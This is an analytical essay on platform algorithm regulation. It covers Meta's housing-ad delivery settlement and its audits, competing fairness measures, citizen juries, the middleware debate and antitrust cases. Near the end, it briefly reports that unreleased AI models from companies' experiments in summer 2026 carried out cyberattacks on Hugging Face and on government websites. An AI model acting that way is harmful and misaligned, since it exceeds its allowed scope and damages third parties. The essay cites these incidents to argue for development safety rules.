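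Once a housing ad is running, the system repeatedly measures the sex and estimated race of the people seeing it. If a group is seeing too few of the ads, the system can raise the advertiser's bids to reach that group. Simons and Ghosh expected that a non-discrimination duty would make platforms completely change the p(click) model. Meta instead kept its predictions and corrected the result by adjusting bids, a choice of method that their proposal allows.

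Variance here means the share of an ad's views that would have to move from one group to another to match the audience eligible to see it. According to the Justice Department, by the end of 2023 Meta had to keep variance by sex at or below 10 per cent for 91.7 per cent of housing ads with at least 1,000 views, and variance by estimated race within the same limit for 81 per cent of those ads. In the job example, the ad for job A goes entirely to men, so its variance is 50 per cent. A limit of 10 per cent would allow the platform to show it to 600 men and 400 women. The two ads would then get 102 clicks, but men would still be one and a half times as likely as women to see the better job.

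Guidehouse, the outside reviewer, reported that Meta met its targets. In one period, 81.3 per cent of ads were within the 10 per cent limit for estimated race, compared with a target of 80.1 per cent for ads with at least 300 views. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the system independently in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. They ran the same ads, for products such as golf and hair care, with and without the system, labelling some as housing ads to switch it on. Variance by race was above 10 per cent in all 18 comparisons without the system and fell below 10 per cent every time with it. The improvement is large, though probably slightly overstated, because the researchers had to estimate the eligible audience from ads that the system had adjusted.

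Meta's compliance left advertisers and users worse off. The ads reached 9.8 per cent fewer people on average, and reaching each thousand people cost 12 per cent more. In four of six comparisons for the hair-care ad, both groups saw less of it. Imana and colleagues got better results by running a separate campaign for each of four groups and dividing the budget equally among them. American advertisers generally cannot do this for housing, jobs or credit, because platforms forbid them to target by sex or race in these areas, but Meta could do it for them.

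Meta also chose to apply the system to job and credit ads, which the settlement did not require. When the researchers labelled the hair-care ad as housing, about 43 to 44 per cent of the people who saw it were Black. With a job or credit label, 55 to 60 per cent were, not far from the 60 to 65 per cent without the system. This was only one ad, but it suggests that the voluntary version is much weaker, as Ghosh would have predicted.

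### Is existing civil rights law enough?

The settlement is also the best argument that the new duty Simons and Ghosh propose is unnecessary, because the government used the 1968 Fair Housing Act to obtain a major change to Meta's algorithms. Federal law also prohibits discrimination in advertising jobs and credit.

In the Hoover paper, Ghosh replies that these laws leave too much out. They generally do not stop a platform from showing investment opportunities to one community and scams to another, and they do not cover political ads or the agency's small-business campaign on Google. Even where the law applies, American courts distinguish between disparate treatment, which is deliberate, and disparate impact, where a neutral rule harms one group more than others. Ad delivery usually raises the issue of disparate impact, and a company may be able to defend itself by giving a good business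 reason for the rule. For example, a platform could say that it shows job ads to the people most likely to click on them.

Because Meta settled, the court did not decide whether this defence would work. Enforcement also depends on who is in power. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. Existing law can clearly have some effect, but a company that expects little enforcement has little reason to look for skew in its own system. A specific duty to measure and explain the results would be harder to ignore, but it would still need a regulator willing to enforce it.

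### Which measure of fairness?

A duty not to discriminate requires a definition of equal treatment, and reasonable definitions conflict. Suppose the platform shows an ad for job A to 500 women and 500 men. Exposure is equal, but 20 women and 30 men click. To get the same number of clicks from each group, the platform would have to show the ad to 600 women and 400 men, which would produce 24 clicks from each. The platform cannot equalise both exposure and clicks while the click rates differ.

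Equal exposure also doesn't show how good the opportunity is. The platform could show everybody job B and still get 100 clicks, as many as with the even mix. That would treat women and men equally by taking the better job away from the men without giving it to any women. Imana and colleagues call this levelling down and recommend that future rules address it explicitly.

Ghosh accepts that people disagree about what fairness means, and he and Simons would let companies explore different criteria. That flexibility is sensible for engineering methods, since Meta's bid adjustments were worse than a simpler alternative. It is riskier for the measure of fairness, because a company could choose one on which it already does well. Even a measure that the government has agreed to can leave large gaps. Meta's targets count views rather than people, so an ad that 100 men each see once and one woman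 sees 100 times would count as perfectly balanced. They also give a tiny campaign the same weight as a huge one. Using data on political ads, Imana and colleagues calculated that a platform could meet the 81 per cent target while exempting the largest 19 per cent of ads, which accounted for 79 per cent of all views. They do not show that Meta did this. Regulators should still set the measure in advance and let the company decide how to meet it.

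### Can audits become a formality?

Ghosh himself notes that Facebook's privacy auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, failed to find the problems that became the Cambridge Analytica scandal. He uses the term "auditor's paradox" for the general problem that auditors become friendly with the companies they are supposed to check and hesitate to criticise them. He proposes that the government hold both the company and its auditors accountable, but he does not say who should choose or pay the auditors.

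Guidehouse shows why this matters. Meta proposed the firm and pays it, though the Justice Department had to consent. Guidehouse receives totals for each ad from Meta, recalculates the variance and compares the result with Meta's. It does not run test ads, and it had to create synthetic data for part of its work because detailed data was unavailable. The settlement requires Meta to supply any information needed to verify its compliance, and the court resolves disputes, but Guidehouse can still detect an arithmetic error much more easily than a false figure. It also receives no data on costs, so it could not have discovered that advertisers were paying more.

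Outside researchers can detect discrimination without the company's permission, as Ali and colleagues did. But they have to infer race, and they can test only the ads they buy. An audit would work better if an official reviewer both ran test ads and checked the platform's internal records.

### Audit duties in 2026

American audit laws have focused on hiring software rather than ad delivery. New York City has enforced the best-known one since July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor compare the tool's results by sex and race every year, and publish a summary. The law sets no pass mark, and employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools fall under it. When Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in early 2024, they found audit reports from only 18. In December 2025, the state comptroller judged the city's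 enforcement ineffective.

States have mostly not required outside audits. Colorado's 2024 law, as first passed, required companies using AI for important decisions to take reasonable care against discrimination, but had them assess their own systems. The legislature postponed the law before anyone had to comply. Illinois has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment since January 2026, without requiring audits. California's employment rules, in force since October 2025, make anti-bias testing relevant when an employer defends itself against a discrimination claim. This gives employers a reason to test but lets them choose the tester. In December 2025, Trump created a federal task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

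Other authors have proposed independent evaluations of general-purpose AI models, mainly for safety and security, but these proposals face the same problem of access. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that auditors cannot examine an AI system rigorously if they can only send it inputs and observe the outputs. In January 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit led by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, proposed outside audits of leading AI companies, ranging from short checks of particular systems to continuous verification. The more demanding audits would require access to the companies' confidential information, which is much more than Guidehouse gets from Meta.

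## Public control of algorithms and the wider digital agenda

An auditor can report that a feed demotes accurate posts or shows a job ad mostly to men, but somebody still has to decide how much of this to tolerate. In *Utilities for Democracy*, Simons and Ghosh argue that Facebook and Google should not make such decisions alone. They think American law already has a category, the public utility, for companies with this much power.

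### Why Facebook and Google might be utilities

Simons and Ghosh begin by claiming that ranking algorithms have become infrastructure for public debate. By their figures, half of Americans got news from Facebook, while Google's search results supplied just over half of the outside traffic to news websites and Facebook another 27 per cent. They also write that, by one measure, more than 70 per cent of all internet traffic passes through sites the two companies own. According to their footnote, that number comes from a blogger's 2017 analysis of data from one web analytics firm, which can't support a claim about the whole internet. The news figures are better evidence and are enough for the argument.

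They argue next that nobody can design this infrastructure without making political choices. Some choices favour one group over another. Simons and Ghosh cite studies in which Facebook's hate speech detection disproportionately demoted posts by African Americans. Other choices involve deep disagreements about values, which better engineering cannot settle. When Donald Trump tweeted during the 2020 Minneapolis protests that "when the looting starts, the shooting starts", Twitter hid the post for glorifying violence, while Facebook left it visible.

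The third premise is the democratic principle that private power shaping the basic terms of citizens' common life must be accountable to the public. If this principle holds, and if Facebook and Google have such power, they should have public duties.

A critic could accept the first two premises and reject the third. Newspaper editors also make political choices that affect public debate, and few people want them to answer to a regulator. Simons and Ghosh would point to the scale of the two platforms and their unilateral control. But they set no threshold, and their definition of a utility could also cover a large television network.

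### Grain warehouses and natural monopoly

The legal idea comes from *Munn v. Illinois* (1877). Illinois had capped the price of storing grain, and the Supreme Court upheld the cap because the warehouses were businesses "affected with a public interest". Reformers later applied the phrase widely. The economist John Maurice Clark's examples in 1926 included electricity, the telephone, radio, flood prevention and public health.

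Most people now think of a utility as a natural monopoly, meaning a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several could. Simons and Ghosh think the idea narrowed to this meaning in the 1970s. The older test was how far a business affects the public, so they take no firm position on whether Facebook and Google are natural monopolies.

*Munn* is a weaker precedent than they suggest. Nine firms controlled Chicago's fourteen grain warehouses and agreed on their prices every year, and the Court stressed that this might amount to a virtual monopoly. Since 1934 the Court has let states regulate the prices of almost any business if they have a good reason, so Congress hardly needs the utility label to regulate prices. A platform today would object on free-speech grounds, and *Munn* is little help there because it settled a dispute about property.

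Ghosh himself argues that the platforms are monopolies. In *Can we make Facebook and Google “democratic utilities?”* (2020), an interview with the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), he said that Facebook had more than half of several markets, and as much as 90 per cent of some, and that it had harmed innovation, quality and price. He counted the data and attention that users give up as the price. CJR also quoted a passage from his book *Terms of Disservice* that calls Facebook, Google and Amazon "out-and-out monopolists". He therefore has two arguments for the same conclusion, and the one in the joint paper would still hold if a court ruled that Facebook has competitors.

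Ghosh used to work at Facebook, and Simons was a paid consultant to the company when the paper came out. Google, Facebook and Twitter also gave unrestricted funding to the Brookings Institution, the think tank that published it. Simons and Ghosh disclose all of this and state that Facebook had no role in the paper. Its proposals would take a good deal of control away from the company, which makes it hard to suspect undue influence, although regulating Facebook as a utility would not break it up.

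They propose four obligations:

1. Respect for public values, including privacy, equal access and the duty not to discriminate.
2. Targeted transparency.
3. Firewalls between a platform's advertising business and its control of public debate.
4. Democratic governance, in which citizens take part in decisions about the algorithms.

### Firewalls between advertising and public debate

Simons and Ghosh want the teams at Facebook and Google that decide how to rank news or handle hate speech to work independently of the teams that earn money from ads. Newspapers traditionally separate advertising sales from news editing in a similar way, so that advertisers cannot buy friendly stories. Simons and Ghosh model their guiding principle on the Radio Act of 1927, which gave broadcasters exclusive licences on condition that they served the public interest.

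Simons and Ghosh admit that there are valid doubts about how well firewalls work at newspapers. On a platform, commercial pressure can also reach engineers through the metrics used to judge them. Suppose Facebook bans all contact between its advertising staff and the engineers who rank the feed, but still judges the engineers by how long people stay on the site. The engineers will keep choosing weights for clicks and shares that hold people there. A useful firewall would have to cover targets and bonuses as well as meetings. Simons and Ghosh don't go into this much detail, though they expect the rules to differ between platforms and change over time.

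### Citizen juries and mini-publics

Simons and Ghosh call democratic governance the most critical of the four obligations. Nearly everyone wants a telephone company to provide cheap and reliable calls, but people disagree much more about what a feed should promote, so a regulator cannot simply define the public interest and enforce it.

They suggest two ways to involve citizens. A citizen jury hears evidence, deliberates and reaches a judgement. A mini-public is more of a forum, where citizens discuss a problem with officials, executives and experts. Regulators and platform executives would agree on a topic for a mini-public each month and could publish recordings of the discussions.

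In the paper's notes, Simons and Ghosh describe two kinds of jury. Regular juries would vote on ordinary changes to content rules, and if a majority rejected a change, the company would have to propose a different one. Larger juries would meet occasionally to consider fundamental questions, such as political advertising. Citizens from across the country would study all the existing evidence and reach an interim judgement, which the same group or another would later review.

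A rule on targeting shows how much the difference matters. Suppose that campaigns can aim political ads at groups of any size, and Facebook proposes a minimum of 1,000 people. On a regular jury of 25, ten members want no minimum. The other fifteen want a minimum of 50,000 but would take 1,000 over nothing. (These numbers are invented.) The proposal passes by 15 votes to 10, although the majority wanted a much tougher rule. If the fifteen vote no, campaigns can go on targeting groups of any size until Facebook makes another proposal, because the jury can't put forward a rule of its own.

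A larger jury avoids this problem because it can recommend the 50,000 minimum itself. It is also more representative. If 55 per cent of the public favours a rule and jurors vote as they felt at the start, a random jury of 25 will reject it about 31 per cent of the time. With 501 jurors the figure is roughly 1 per cent. (Deliberation should change some minds, which is the point of having it.)

But Simons and Ghosh would leave the company to explore how best to carry out a larger jury's recommendations. If the jury asked for "broad" audiences, Facebook could decide that 1,000 people was broad enough. The larger jury therefore depends on the company to act on its answer to an open question, whereas the small jury has a real veto, though over a question that somebody else has framed. A mini-public has even less power than either jury. It could help to define a misleading political ad, but the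 executives who share control of its agenda could exclude targeting.

### Objections to public control

The greatest danger is that the government would use these powers to influence what people say. Simons and Ghosh reply that federal agencies would not dictate how to govern public debate. The law would require a process in which citizens made the judgements. Juries do put some distance between officials and individual decisions, but the comparison with radio weakens this reply, because Simons and Ghosh also note that broadcasters can lose their licences for failing to serve the public interest. An administration could use such a threat against a platform whose politics it disliked. Independent selection of jurors and regulators would reduce the risk, but they say little about either.

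Regulation may also protect the companies it is meant to restrain. The writer Cory Doctorow, discussing content rules in general, including European hate speech laws, told CJR that rules with high compliance costs mainly benefit monopolies, which can afford them when new firms cannot. Simons and Ghosh have a fairly good answer, since the duties they propose would fall only on the dominant platforms. They also want stronger antitrust enforcement, and call the choice between antitrust and utility regulation a false one. Still, if Congress later extended the duties to smaller firms, Doctorow's objection would apply in full.

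Another worry is that citizens' panels would have no power, and Facebook's history gives good reason for it. In 2012 the company asked its users whether to abolish their right to vote on its policies. About 670,000 people voted, and 88 per cent wanted to keep the right. Facebook abolished it anyway, because it treated a vote as binding only if 30 per cent of all users, about 300 million people, took part. The regular juries' veto partly addresses this worry. For the larger juries, Congress would have to require the company to follow the judgement, or at least let a regulator check whether it had.

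### Transparency, privacy and competition

Ghosh always meant rules for algorithms to be part of a wider agenda. *Digital Deceit II*, his 2018 report with Scott, combines them with privacy rights and competition policy. People would get legal control over how companies collect and use their data. Stricter merger rules, antitrust reform and a right to move personal data to another service would make it easier to leave a dominant platform.

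His reasons follow from his account of the business model. A company that has to explain its feed can keep collecting the same data. If a regulator orders it to give engagement less weight in ranking, it still has a strong financial incentive to look for a way around the order. And users who dislike what they learn from disclosure need another service to switch to.

This argument is convincing about disclosure but less so about binding rules with measurable targets. Meta's settlement over housing ads changed who saw them without changing its business model. A narrow rule can work if someone outside the company can measure the result, and it is much easier to measure who sees an ad than to measure the quality of public debate.

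Simons and Ghosh propose two main reforms on competition. Courts should demand less proof from those who sue dominant platforms, because failing to act also does harm. And the law should presume that a dominant platform's acquisitions harm competition unless the company can show otherwise. At present the government has to prove the harm, often before anyone knows whether the smaller firm would have become a serious rival.

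Herbert Hovenkamp, a leading antitrust scholar, argues in *Antitrust and Platform Monopoly* that large platforms are not "winner-take-all" firms, so antitrust suits against particular companies deal with most threats to competition better than regulation does. He makes an exception for a few areas such as consumer privacy. His argument does not weaken the political half of Simons and Ghosh's case, because two competing feeds could both be bad for public debate.

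### The exchange with Francis Fukuyama

In April 2021 the political scientist Francis Fukuyama proposed a different remedy, which he called middleware. Each user would choose an independent company to filter or label political content on Facebook or Twitter. This would reduce the platform's power over political speech substantially without giving that power to a government. According to *Scholars Reckon with Democracy and Social Media* (Reisman, 2021), a sympathetic account of the debate, Fukuyama doubted that break-ups, data portability or privacy laws would achieve as much.

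Ghosh wrote a reply with Ramesh Srinivasan, a professor of information studies at the University of California, Los Angeles. In *The Future of Platform Power*, Ghosh and Srinivasan (2021) argue that the platforms' harms come from their business model, which outsourcing moderation does not address. They again call for privacy, algorithmic transparency and competition, and treat privacy as the most urgent. They also describe the dominant platforms as natural monopolies, a claim that Simons and Ghosh had declined to make a year earlier.

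Srinivasan explained their objection most clearly in an interview in Hendrix (2021), *Reconciling Social Media & Democracy*. A middleware company might remove some of the worst posts, but the platform's algorithm would still push the most provocative of the rest to the top. He liked parts of Fukuyama's idea and wanted it as one component of a larger plan, with public-interest organisations involved in moderation and audits.

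His objection is sound if the middleware only filters posts, but if it also ranks them, a user could choose a feed that ignores engagement. The browser extension that reordered partisan posts on X did something close to this. Even then, the platform would keep collecting data and selling ads. Nathalie Maréchal, another of Fukuyama's critics, warned that middleware companies funded by a share of the ad revenue would want engagement too.

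Fukuyama (2021), in *Solving for a Moving Target*, answered that middleware was never meant to eliminate harmful content. He thought it illegitimate for either governments or companies to suppress lawful political speech, and he feared that privacy rules might help incumbents, which already hold enormous amounts of data. The lawyer Daphne Keller, formerly of Google, added that middleware, unlike many other proposals, would not violate the First Amendment. In the United States, this is its biggest advantage over Ghosh's programme. An article in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, suggests another advantage, because detailed rules on conduct need constant monitoring and companies with enough money at stake usually find loopholes.

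Middleware has its own problems. Keller asked who would pay for it and how a filter could read posts by a user's friends without their consent. Cambridge Analytica got much of its data by accessing friends' information without consent. Singh (2025), in *Social Media Through Middleware*, also examines the privacy problem and the risk that a few middleware companies would dominate. Fukuyama, Keller and Reisman continued to develop the idea with Hogg, DiResta and colleagues (2024) in *Shaping the Future of Social Media with Middleware*.

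### Privacy law and the antitrust cases

The privacy part of Ghosh's agenda has made little progress in Congress. A House committee approved a general privacy bill by 53 votes to 2 in July 2022, but the full House never voted on it. Another attempt stalled in 2024. Around twenty states have passed their own privacy laws, so Americans' rights over their data depend on where they live.

Antitrust cases went further, with mixed results. In August 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search. A year later he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but banned exclusive distribution deals and ordered the company to share some search data with competitors. Both sides appealed in early 2026. In April 2025 another judge found that Google had illegally monopolised two markets for advertising technology, one of them ad exchanges. That ruling supports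 what Ghosh told CJR about Google's purchase of DoubleClick, the company its ad exchange came from.

The government, however, lost its case against Meta. In November 2025 a judge ruled that the Federal Trade Commission had not proved that Meta still held a monopoly in social networking, given competition from TikTok and YouTube. The commission appealed in January 2026. Simons and Ghosh had predicted in 2020 that defining Facebook's market would be difficult, and the government lost largely on that issue. The ruling counts against Ghosh's claim that Facebook is a dominant monopoly, though the market the judge assessed had changed a good deal since Ghosh made the claim.

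None of these decisions sets rules for how a company ranks political posts. This fits the view of Simons and Ghosh, who see antitrust as a way to protect competition and want other laws to address the remaining problems.

### From platforms to AI regulation

Ghosh's most direct proposal on AI policy is a June 2021 memo to the new Biden administration, *Enabling Responsible U.S. Leadership on Global AI Regulation*. In it, Abecassis, Ghosh, Loveridge and Noor (2021) object that American policy had concentrated on national security and competitiveness. They were referring to the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created in 2018, and an early 2019 executive order on AI leadership. They thought neither had seriously engaged with the problems of international governance. *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the first Trump administration's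 priorities similarly, adding that the administration also wanted looser regulation.

The four wanted the United States to invest in the international forums already discussing digital rules, and to promote a "collective digital rights agenda" there with like-minded governments. The agenda would cover how commercial algorithms and automated decisions affect people everywhere. Almost all the debate was taking place in Washington and the rich countries, and the four wanted officials to pay special attention to people elsewhere. Otherwise, they argued, the internet might split into blocs with incompatible rules, a "splinternet".

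Asking for an inclusive process is in some tension with asking the world to converge on rules "under U.S. leadership". Countries with little say might feel that this arrangement gives them few rights. A Paris Peace Forum paper (2022) gave priority to the interests of the Global South and less attention to who should lead. Washington did not keep to the course the memo recommended. Lawfare reported that American representatives refused to sign the only joint international statement at the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

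The memo used "AI" mainly to mean the commercial algorithms that Ghosh had been writing about for years. His case for linking AI rules to privacy and competition is reasonable for these algorithms, because the same companies hold the data, run the algorithms and dominate the markets. The link is much weaker for harms that don't involve advertising or personal data.

The best example comes from summer 2026, when AI companies' badly designed experiments led to cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and on government websites in Australia and the United States, according to MacCarthy and Beier (2026) in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*. The companies had not yet released the models involved. Passing a privacy law, breaking up a company or clearly explaining a news feed would not have prevented the attacks, so MacCarthy and Beier want legal safety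 rules for development and testing. Anderljung and Korinek (2024) had already called for oversight, reporting and risk management for the most advanced systems in *Frontier AI Regulation*.

Governments' own use of AI is another reason for a separate law. India's government now says that the country may need one, and Pattanaik (2026), in *From Guidelines to Law*, argues that such a law should hold the state to the same standard as business. Ghosh's main proposals are about companies that sell attention, so they don't suit a welfare office that uses an algorithm to refuse benefits. His call for outside audits of automated systems with a high social impact would apply more easily to governments.

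Ghosh does not seem to have joined this later debate. The Federation of American Scientists' page on him lists nothing after the June 2021 memo, and searches of the web and news found no statement from him on generative AI since 2022.
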